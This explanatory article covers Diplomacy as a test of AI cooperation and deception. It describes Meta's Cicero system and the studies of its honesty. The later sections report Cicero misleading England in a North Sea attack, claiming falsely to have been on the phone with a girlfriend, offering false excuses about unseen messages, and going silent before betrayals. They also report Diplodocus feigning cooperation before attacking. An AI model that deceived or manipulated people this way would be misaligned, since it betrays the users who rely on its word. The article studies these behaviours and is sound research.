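# Diplomacy as a test of cooperation and betrayal among language-model agents after Cicero

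## What is Diplomacy, and why use it to study cooperation and betrayal?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each running one European country in the years before the First World War, compete for control of the continent. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. The game has no dice, and players spend most of their time talking. They offer alliances, trade information, threaten and plead. Each player then secretly writes orders for their armies and fleets, and no promise they have made is binding.

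Computer scientists have written programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s. The game drew wider attention in 2022, when Meta's Cicero, a program that combined a language model with a planning system, played it at a human level. Researchers have since had general-purpose language models play the game to find out whether they cooperate, whether other players can exploit their cooperation, and when they lie.

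### The rules

Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players draw their countries at random, and that draw is the only element of chance. The seven countries, or powers, are Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 marked provinces, called supply centres. Russia starts with four and every other power with three, which leaves 12 without an owner. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so a power that takes centres also gains units. The first power to own 18 centres, just over half, wins. If no power does, the survivors can agree to share a draw. Players may also agree in advance to end the game after a certain year or at a time limit.

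Each turn covers half a year and opens with negotiation, which in face-to-face play lasts 30 minutes for the first turn and 15 minutes for later ones. Players may say anything to anyone. They can withdraw to another room, eavesdrop, spread rumours or sign a treaty, but nothing they say or sign is binding. After negotiating, each player writes one order for every unit: hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, for a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. Everyone reveals their orders simultaneously. After each autumn turn, the players count their centres and add or remove units to match.

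### Why nobody gets far alone

All units are equally strong, and a province has room for only one. If one unit attacks a province held by an enemy unit, their strengths are equal and neither moves, so the attacker needs support to take the province. A supporting unit gives up its own move to add one to another unit's strength. It must be able to reach the contested province, but it need not be next to the unit it supports, and it may belong to a different player.

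Suppose Russia has an army in Prussia. Germany has an army next door in Silesia and wants to take Prussia, from which it could threaten the Russian centre at Warsaw. England has a fleet in the Baltic Sea, which also borders Prussia, and promises during the negotiation to support the German attack. If the fleet supports the attack, Germany has strength two against Russia's one, so the German army takes Prussia and the Russian army must retreat or disband. If the fleet only holds its position, the two sides are equal at strength one, and both armies stay where they are.

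England could instead sail its fleet from the Baltic into Berlin, a supply centre that now stands empty. If this is an autumn turn, England captures the centre, which entitles it to one more unit and Germany to one fewer. Germany could have prevented this by ordering its army back to Berlin, because two equal units that try to enter the same province block each other. But Germany was counting on England, and it learns of the change only when the players read out their orders.

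A power can support its own attacks, and large powers do, but each power starts with only three or four units and has neighbours on several sides, so few can spare enough units. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) call cooperation almost essential to victory, although only one player can win. They add that games between experienced players often end in a draw, because the others will band together to keep a leader from reaching the 18 supply centres needed to win.

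### Shared interests inside a contest

Diplomacy is constant-sum across all seven powers, so whatever one player gains, others lose. Under one common way of scoring an unfinished game, each power's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If five survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, they score 40%, 25.6%, 14.4%, 10% and 10%. The scores add up to 100% however the centres change hands. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Welfare Diplomacy* that no outcome is better for everybody than any other, so there is nothing for all seven players to cooperate towards.

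The combined score of a smaller group is not fixed. If the two five-centre powers each take a centre from the leader, the holdings become 8, 8, 6, 6 and 6, and each of the two scores about 15% instead of 10%. They share an interest in the attack but remain rivals in everything else. Game theorists call a situation with both shared and conflicting interests a mixed-motive game.

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) isolated the difficulty in a much simpler game called Gifting. Three players each start with a pile of chips in their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of those chips to another player or discard it. When the piles are gone, the player who has received the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first split it. If everyone discards their chips, all three tie and get a third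 each. If two players swap chips, they get half each and the third gets nothing.

The temptation shows up most clearly in a cut-down version with one chip per player. Let the third player always discard, and let the other two choose at the same time. Their payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are:

| | Second player gives | Second player discards |
|---|---|---|
| **First player gives** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
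| **First player discards** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Each partner gets more by discarding, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both give than if they both discard. This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest. It arises here even though the three players together always receive exactly 1.

Hughes and colleagues then trained agents on the full game by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise its score. Three agents that learned independently soon stopped giving and settled into three-way draws. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied its partner's behaviour, the partner learned to give. Alliances also formed when agents could sign contracts that the software enforced. The same kind of dilemma arises outside Gifting. In 54%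 of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, one player following a fixed policy could create it for the other two. Diplomacy players face it too, but they can only negotiate, because their agreements are not enforceable.

### What a promise is worth

Economists call such words cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect the outcome. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that cheap talk conveys nothing between two players whose interests are completely opposed. Each player should ignore anything the other would like them to believe. Messages can be informative when the players' interests overlap.

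Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, offer two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. Some messages in Diplomacy pass both tests. A support order fails unless it names the exact move that the other unit makes, so if Germany wants England's support to take Prussia, it has good reason to tell England exactly where its army is going and then to send it there.

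England's promise of support is not self-signalling, because England wants Germany to believe it whether the fleet is going to help in Prussia or sail into Berlin. If this were the only turn, the promise would not be self-committing either. Farrell and Rabin make the same point with a prisoner's dilemma about two people on a joint project. If both work hard, they get 7 each, and if both slack, they get 6 each. If only one works hard, the worker gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, so in a single round neither has reason to believe the other's promise to work hard.

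The incentives change when the game is repeated. Farrell and Rabin discuss two firms that deal with each other repeatedly, each keeping to an agreement until the other breaks it and refusing to cooperate from then on. If the players in the joint project follow that rule, a player who cheats gains 1 at once, getting 8 instead of 7, and loses 1 in every later round, getting 6 instead of 7. If the player gives each round δ times the weight of the round before, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain whenever δ is one half or more. A player who cares that much about the future has a reason to keep the promise, which makes it self-committing.

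It is still not self-signalling, because someone who planned to cheat would use the same words. Farrell and Rabin think such talk can be useful anyway, and they add that real people seem to lie less and doubt each other less than game theory predicts.

In the Baltic, Germany can reasonably place some trust in England's promise if England will need German help again next spring. The five other players are also watching, and may judge from England's conduct whether it would be a reliable ally. But England's incentive to keep its word depends on what could happen later in the game. That incentive weakens if losing Berlin would leave Germany too weak to retaliate, and it disappears if Berlin would be England's eighteenth centre, since England would then win and the game would end.

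### Lies, broken promises and betrayals

A *lie* is a message stating a plan or belief that the sender does not hold when sending it. In an example from Renegade Game Studios' rulebook, Russia tells Germany that a Russian army will leave Prussia but orders the army to hold, so the German units moving up behind it are stuck. A lie need not contain a promise. Turkey also lies if it warns Austria of an Italian attack that Turkey does not believe is coming.

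A *broken promise* is a stated commitment that the sender does not keep in its later orders, even if it meant to keep it at the time. For example, England might tell France that it will move its fleet out of the English Channel, and mean it. If England then hears a rumour of a French landing and leaves the fleet where it is, it has broken its promise without having lied.

A *betrayal*, which players call a stab, is attacking a power or withholding agreed help while that power relies on an agreement. England commits one when its fleet enters Berlin while the German army is away on the joint attack. England also lied if it already planned this when it offered support. If it noticed the empty city only after negotiations ended, it broke its promise but had not lied. The messages and orders look the same in both cases, so counting lies requires further evidence of what the player intended at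 the time.

### Playing with and without messages

In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely. The no-press version allows no messages, so players can signal only through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit without being asked.

Programs became strong at no-press play first. Gray and colleagues built SearchBot by imitating human games and adding a one-turn search. Its average score was 26.6% in anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website, where the average player scores 14.3%, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. Two years later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a 200-game tournament with 62 people in which two versions of an agent named Diplodocus came first and third in the ratings.

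Self-play, in which an agent learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself, had already produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go. It works less well where players must cooperate, because the copies can settle on habits that outsiders don't share. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human games. A single DORA among agents trained on human games did no better than average, and one of those agents among DORAs lost by a wide margin, because each had learned to cooperate with its own kind. Bakhtin and colleagues addressed this by keeping Diplodocus close to human play during training. They also observed that an agent inventing its own language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

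A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a written description of the game and the messages so far, then uses the model's replies as its own messages and orders, so it can use English from the start. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) value the game as a test for such agents because a player has to manage alliances and foresee betrayals over many turns, while the fixed rules still give a clear measure of success. They report that general-purpose models make promises, scheme and betray without any special training. The online publication Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a contest between language models, in June 2025 to see whether models built to be faithful assistants would keep their promises while competing.

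The standard game also has a drawback for this purpose. Mukobi and colleagues argue that because players can gain only at each other's expense, a skilled player will put much of their effort into deceiving and undermining rivals, and relatively little into finding goals to share. Lying is legal in Diplomacy and often sensible for a model. Mukobi and colleagues therefore introduced Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which powers score points for centres they do not use to support units, so all seven can do well at once.

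## How did Cicero turn a plan into a negotiation?

The language-model agents described so far use one model for both messages and orders. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, divided the work: a planning program chose the orders, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. During each turn, Cicero repeated the same cycle:

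1. The planner predicted what every other power would order, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose the orders for Cicero's own units that would do best against those predictions.
3. It picked orders that it would like the player it was about to write to to give. These and Cicero's own orders together formed the *intent* of the next message.
4. The language model wrote candidate messages to match the intent, and filters discarded the bad ones.
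5. Whenever Cicero sent or received a message, it planned again. When time ran out, it submitted its latest orders.

The team trained the system on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these games, 40,408 included messages between players, almost 13 million messages in all.

### Why neither self-play nor imitation was enough

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play with enough computing power leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* reports that DORA, the agent that learned without human games, averaged 78% against top human players in such a game, a version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria.

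DORA did worse in the full seven-player game. In the tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues held to test Diplodocus with human players, DORA scored 13%, while the better version of Diplodocus scored 27%. DORA also did poorly when playing with separately trained copies of itself. When the researchers trained it twice and put one copy from one run in games with six from the other, the single copy scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run it came from. Both scores were well below an equal share of 14.3%.

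The two runs had probably learned different conventions, such as which of two allied units attacks and which supports. Messages add to the problem. In earlier experiments, agents that learned to negotiate by self-play succeeded at their task but used language that people could not interpret.

An agent that relies only on imitating people has a different weakness, which is that another player could steer it with a false message. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe a model trained to predict human orders from the board and the messages. It first gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Then Russia wrote to England, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85% chance of a convoy to Belgium, which was what Russia wanted. People usually send such thanks after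 a real agreement, so the model had learned to associate the thanks with the move.

### Planning that stays close to human play

Cicero's planner combined the two approaches. It used versions of an algorithm named piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. The algorithm assumes that each player *i* tries to maximise

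Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where:

- πᵢ is the player's policy, which gives a probability to each set of orders the player could submit, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone else.
- uᵢ is the expected value of that policy, here the share of the final score that the player can expect.
- τᵢ is the anchor policy, the probabilities that an imitation model gives for a human player in the same position.
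- KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all sets of orders *a* of πᵢ(*a*) log[πᵢ(*a*)/τᵢ(*a*)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the player favours orders that people rarely give.
- λ sets how heavily that departure counts.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each set of orders a probability proportional to τᵢ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ), where Q(*a*) is the expected value of those orders. Suppose people in some position hold 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth an extra five percentage points of the final score. The predicted chance of an attack then rises from 20% to 29% if λ is 0.1, and to 97% if λ is 0.01. In the game, the other players also adjust, so the algorithm recalculates the policies many times and averages the results, moving towards an equilibrium.

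Jacob and colleagues tested the method in no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, their agent predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, which pulled it only mildly towards human habits, it scored higher and predicted human orders more accurately than the same kind of search without a penalty.

Some players follow habit more closely than others, so Cicero used a range of λ values, from 0.001 to 0.3 before adjusting for the position. It learned to estimate expected values through self-play, with a penalty that kept the games close to human play. Those games contained no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computing. In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32%, compared with about 26% when its value estimates were learned only from human games.

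### From conversation to orders

Messages affected Cicero's plan through the anchor policy, because the imitation model read the conversation as well as the board. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for a French withdrawal, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, and pulls its own fleet back. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England also demands that French armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

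Cicero predicted another player's orders without classifying messages as true or false. It started from the anchor policy, which reflected what people usually do after such a conversation, and the value term then shifted the prediction towards whatever would benefit that player. This protected Cicero from tricks like Russia's false thanks, because it gave little weight to orders that would hurt the player issuing them.

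Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so the planner worked through Cicero's relations with each of the other six players separately. It then combined the six predictions, allowing for the chance that some of those players had made plans among themselves. Finally, it chose the set of orders with the highest value of

uᵢ(*a*, π₋ᵢ) + λ log τᵢ(*a*)

with λ at only 0.003. The second term favours orders that fit what Cicero has said, but not by much. If one set of orders is ten times as likely as another under the anchor policy, it gains a bonus of 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of the final score. Cicero's past words could therefore settle a close choice, but a clearly better move would outweigh them.

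### Teaching a language model to follow the plan

To train the language model to follow a plan, the team needed messages paired with the plans behind them, but human players had left only their messages and final orders. Those orders are an unreliable sign of what a message meant, because the sender may have been lying or may have changed plans later. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore defined a message's intent as the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation ended there, and trained a second model to infer those orders.

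To reduce the effect of lies, Cicero's developers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive from the training data for the model that inferred players' intents. They found these turns by estimating how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". To exclude later changes of plan, they showed the model each conversation only up to the message whose intent it was inferring. They also added invented messages in which the two players confirmed that they had entered their orders. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the inferred intents contained the right orders 97% of the time, up from 77% for the basic version.

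The team then took a language model already trained on internet text, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They trained it further to predict each human message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders, the sender's rating and the inferred intent. During play, the planner supplied the intent, and the team set the rating to the top band so that the model would imitate better players.

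Cicero's half of the intent was the set of orders it planned to submit. For the recipient's half, the planner picked the orders that would help Cicero most, out of those that the recipient might well give and that a person might suggest at that point in the conversation. If these orders included supporting Cicero's move into Bulgaria, the model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

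Expert players judged messages for 126 positions. They rated 93% of them as consistent with Cicero's plan when the model was given the intent, 83% when it was given the board but not the intent, and 76% when it was given only the conversation.

### Filtering the messages

The language model still made mistakes, such as referring to moves that had never happened. The team trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, such as messages that had a place name swapped or that came from a model that had no access to the board state. Together, the classifiers rejected 53% of the messages that Cicero generated in its league games.

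Another filter rejected a message if sending it would make Cicero's intended orders seem noticeably less likely. In tests, it rejected 65% of the messages that contradicted those orders, but also 24% of the others.

A message could also reveal too much of the plan. If Cicero told Germany that it was about to enter Berlin, Germany would have time to defend the city. Cicero therefore generated eight candidate messages, predicted how the recipient would respond to each, and estimated how well its planned orders would then do. When the estimates differed enough, it discarded the worst three. When experts compared discarded messages with accepted ones and had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. Simpler rules blocked insults, repetition and subjects Cicero had no information about, such as time zones.

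### What kept the messages honest, and what did not

Cicero's design encouraged it to be honest about its own orders for the current turn. Its language model based messages on the orders Cicero planned, and a filter removed many messages that contradicted them. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this design partly because it helped Cicero coordinate with other players, and they describe the agent as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to.

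But the plan could change after Cicero sent a message. For example, playing England with a fleet in the Baltic, Cicero could promise Germany support, then change its plan after a message from Russia and sail into Berlin. It would have broken its promise without having lied. The system kept no list of promises to check new orders against. Only the small bonus for orders that fit the conversation favoured keeping promises. Cicero also did not consider how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so the planner did not account for the trust it might lose by breaking a promise.

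Promises about later turns were even less closely tied to Cicero's planning. The planner chose intended orders only for the current turn, and an imitation model supplied the orders for later turns. A message about next spring could therefore describe what a human player might do rather than anything the planner had decided.

The filters also allowed Cicero to withhold information. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, says that when Cicero planned to stab another player, it generated honest messages about the attack, the value filter rejected them all, and Cicero went silent. His account goes further than the supplement, in which that filter removes only three of eight candidate messages.

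According to Zijlstra, after making a move that a partner would dislike, Cicero quite often began the next turn by apologising for not having seen the partner's message in time. He presumes it learned this from people, who often say the same after a silence. Partners frequently accepted the excuse and kept cooperating. Intents covered only orders, so they did not constrain what Cicero said about which messages it had read.

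### The league trial

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, and games stopped at the end of 1908 if nobody had won. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game, and faced 82 different people.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its human opponents. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's success lowered its opponents' average. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Among all 83 participants it came tenth, but six of the nine people above it had played only once. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held as part of the league.

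The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the team revealed only afterwards that a program had played in these games, because they expected people who knew to try to identify it and treat it differently. No message during play suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short negotiations helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and suggest longer negotiations as a harder test.

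The league scores measure the planner and the language model together, so they cannot show how much negotiation contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later found that Cicero could still win after losing some of its ability to communicate.

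## Did Cicero win by negotiating, and did it deceive?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tested Cicero's negotiating in two sets of games. In one, Cicero played against people while the researchers recorded what each player planned, promised and did. In the other, Cicero played only copies of itself, and the researchers limited what some of the copies could say.

### Twenty-four games against people

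Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. People played 69 powers in total and Cicero played 99. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Negotiations lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league, and games typically ended after seven game years. Unlike the league players, these players knew from the start that they would face a program.

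Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the places and would have won about 14 if every place had an equal chance. The results for individual powers are more informative, and they show that Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven. The gap varied widely. Cicero averaged 7.9 centres as Austria, where people averaged 1.0, but only 4.1 as Italy, where people averaged 3.9. Some of these averages come from very few games; people played England only five times.

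### Turning messages into promises

To compare players' messages with their orders, the researchers had to extract moves from ordinary English. They used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence. Annotators applied it to 8,878 passages from earlier games between people. About half of these contained no move ("Lemme think about your idea"), and most of the others left something out, such as where a unit was. The researchers then trained a program on these examples to translate new messages into the notation.

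They compared the moves in each message with two sets of orders. Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they were planning to give, and Cicero's initial plans came from its own records. After the negotiation, everyone submitted final orders. This gave two measures:

- A player broke a promise if it said it would make a move and its final orders did not include that move.
- A player persuaded another if it suggested a move that was missing from the other's initial plan but present in the other's final orders.

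Suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany agrees and moves to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees but then attacks the English in Norway, it has broken a promise.

Neither measure identifies lies, so people also marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. Nobody labelled Cicero's messages as it sent them, so the study has no count of its lies.

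### What the comparison found

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise | Suggestions that persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

The researchers conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero, but the evidence on broken promises is weak. The percentages are shares of all messages, not of all promises, so Cicero may have kept more of its promises or made fewer of them per message. The detection program was also unreliable. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39 as broken promises. Experts agreed with 20 of those and found another eight it had missed. The program also could not detect a false offer of alliance that named no move, and people often lied about alliances.

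The players' own truth labels were not a reliable check either. In one game, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy, though it may have meant to keep the agreement when it sent the message.

People distrusted Cicero more than each other, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies. People told each other 45 lies by their own count, and the recipients spotted only five.

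The persuasion figures are more reliable, because experts agreed with about four in five of the cases that the detection program found. Cicero and people made suggestions equally often, in about 8% of messages, but people were twice as successful at persuading other people. Players knew that some opponents were programs, and they may have refused advice because they thought it came from one, which could explain part of the gap.

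It is less clear how well the players could tell which opponents were Cicero. By the end of a game, their guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect guesses. But most of their opponents were Cicero, so under the usual formula a player who guessed Cicero every time would also have scored about 0.8.

Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying of Cicero, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." May adds that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before, and that its messages do not reflect what it is doing. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the study's figures, in which Cicero's messages conflicted with its orders less often than people's messages did.

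### Taking away Cicero's words

The researchers also ran 180 games with Cicero playing all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played without any. The three talkers always had the same kind of communication, and the researchers ran 60 games with each kind:

- **Full language:** Cicero wrote messages as usual.
- **Moves only:** a message went through only if it concerned actions in the game.
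- **Random:** Cicero sent messages from old games. These matched the sender, recipient and year, but usually had nothing to do with the current position.

The researchers estimated how many centres each kind of communication was worth, controlling for the power that each copy played. Moves-only messages added the most, at 0.2 centres compared with random messages, but neither moves-only messages nor full language made a statistically significant difference. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The researchers conclude that Cicero wins through tactics and that its ability to communicate plays no clear role.

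These games directly show that Cicero gains little from talking to copies of itself. The copies use the same planner and the same model of human play, so they can predict each other fairly well without communicating. People are less predictable to Cicero, and it may gain more from learning their plans or influencing them.

The results are also consistent with a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for moves-only messages runs from a loss of 0.5 centres to a gain of 0.9. Players hold just under five centres on average, so a gain of 0.9 would increase that by almost a fifth.

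A stronger test would restrict Cicero's messages while its human opponents went on talking freely. The researchers planned five to ten games against people in which Cicero could send only messages about moves, but they reported no results. A completely silent Cicero might do badly against people who could still talk, because its neighbours could arrange an attack on it while it had no way to arrange anything with them. Cicero might therefore need to negotiate to win, even if it negotiates no better than its opponents.

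Diplodocus provides further evidence that planning matters. It planned in a similar way to Cicero and scored about as well in its no-press tournament as Cicero did in its league. The scores are not directly comparable because the players and formats differed, but Diplodocus's planning earned it nearly twice an equal share without any conversation. Most likely, planning gave Cicero its advantage over people, and its messages were good enough to keep it from being shut out of alliances. Nobody has yet tested whether the messages had that effect.

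### The charge of deception

A program can deceive people even if it gains little from doing so. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own. They go further in their central charge, arguing that Cicero planned some of its deceptions in advance and made a promise that it never intended to keep.

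In their main example, Cicero played France. It first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, which borders several English provinces, including London. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved into the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and mentioned that England was expecting French support. Cicero finished the game with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up.

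Park and colleagues give other examples. Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, later explaining that it had expected Russia to attack first. In another game, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

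### Did Cicero lie or change its plan?

Cicero's developers had already offered a different explanation for its broken promises. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mike Lewis, a member of the team, who wrote that Cicero was designed "to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". The team answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, and Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on Cicero, wrote there that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. He said the team could see from its internal workings that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

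Park and colleagues reject this explanation for the North Sea case because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack with Germany. But Cicero planned again after each message, so the order of the messages doesn't rule the explanation out. Cicero could have planned to attack while writing to Germany, switched to defending England while writing to England, and then switched back.

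*We need to talk about Cicero*, another LessWrong essay, concedes that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. England was misled and left open to attack, whatever Cicero was planning at the time. The essay gives the example of two people who agree to share a flat. If one is offered a job in another town and says so at once, they have changed their mind, but if they say nothing for weeks, the other has good reason to feel deceived. No rule made Cicero tell a partner when its plan changed, and in the North Sea case it told Germany about England's mistaken expectation but did not correct England.

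That makes Cicero's conduct a betrayal, and it fits the definition of deception that Park and colleagues use, but it does not show that the promise was a lie. To establish that, we would need to know what orders Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. The promise was a lie if those orders included helping Germany into the North Sea, but if they protected England, Cicero made the promise sincerely and broke it later.

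Cicero's filter for messages that contradicted its plan missed some of them, so a lie of this kind could have got through. The value filter could even have favoured a lie, because if Cicero was planning an attack, that filter was more likely to remove an honest warning than a false reassurance. Cicero could therefore have sent a useful lie without any part of the system being designed to produce one.

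*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who made the related point that a system built from honest parts can still act deceptively. Diplodocus came close to doing so without using language. In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Markus Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a game where Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason, which he took as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack.

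A log of Cicero's plans would settle individual cases, and a count across many games would show whether those cases were typical. If Cicero's plans changed mainly in response to new information, some changes should have helped the player it had just made a promise to. If it nearly always turned on players just after they had relied on its promises, that would suggest it was exploiting their trust, even if each promise matched its plan at the time. Researchers could also rerun the planner from the same position without England's replies to see whether they had changed the plan.

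The published evidence does not establish how often Cicero deceived other players. Park and colleagues selected striking examples and did not estimate how common they were. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counted broken promises, but used Cicero's recorded plans only to measure persuasion. Later work, including *Should I Trust You?* (2025), has tried to detect deception from the board position. That paper uses a reward model from Cicero to find proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

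The remark about the girlfriend was false when Cicero sent it, so no change of plan can explain it. Cicero's safeguards covered only what it said about its moves, so they did not apply to this remark or to the excuse about unseen messages.

### Why experts say lies must be rare

Zijlstra says that Cicero's developers had a strategic reason for tying its messages to its plans. Each lie makes the other player less willing to trust you, so lying in Diplomacy works only if you do it sparingly. Adam Lerer, another member of the team, gave a similar reason in a comment that *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes. He said the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt its chances of cooperating later. A player who underestimates that harm will lie too often.

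In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Goff said that Cicero performed better when it did not lie, even if it told a player that it was about to attack, because that player would then believe it when it promised not to attack. He gave no figures to support this. He also said that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly.

Zijlstra remembers Cicero as more evasive. It went silent before a stab, and it sometimes also stopped replying when an ally rejected its plan and suggested one that was worse for Cicero. Its excuse about unseen messages worked only if Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player, which fits the experts' view that deception depends on trust and uses it up.

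Strong players still deceive sometimes. *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, who says that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless". Players who meet again at tournaments also have a reputation to protect. In Cicero's league, players could not see each other's usernames during a game, so a lie mainly risked the trust built up in that game.

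The 24 games against people offer some support for the idea that people lie more often when they expect fewer consequences. Players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages that people sent. But people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as they wrote to each other, so lies made up about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to other people, a smaller relative gap but still a large one. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

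## What happens when powers are rewarded for peace?

In standard Diplomacy, a player who betrays an ally at the right moment may be playing well, so it is hard to tell a poor cooperator from a good competitor. Mukobi and colleagues designed Welfare Diplomacy to avoid this problem. They used it to find out how well language models do when copies of one model play every power, and what happens when one or two players turn on the rest.

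### How the scoring works

The map, the units and the orders are the same as in the standard game. Three rules differ:

- Each winter, every power scores one welfare point for each supply centre it owns, minus one for each unit it keeps.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, which all the players know from the start. Reaching 18 centres does not end it.
- Each player tries to collect as many points as possible over the whole game. Nobody wins, and finishing ahead of the others counts for nothing.

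Powers may also keep fewer units than they have centres. In winter, a power can either disband as many units as it likes or build new ones in its empty home centres, as long as it never has more units than centres. A power with five centres and three units scores 2 that winter, but 5 if it disbands all three units first.

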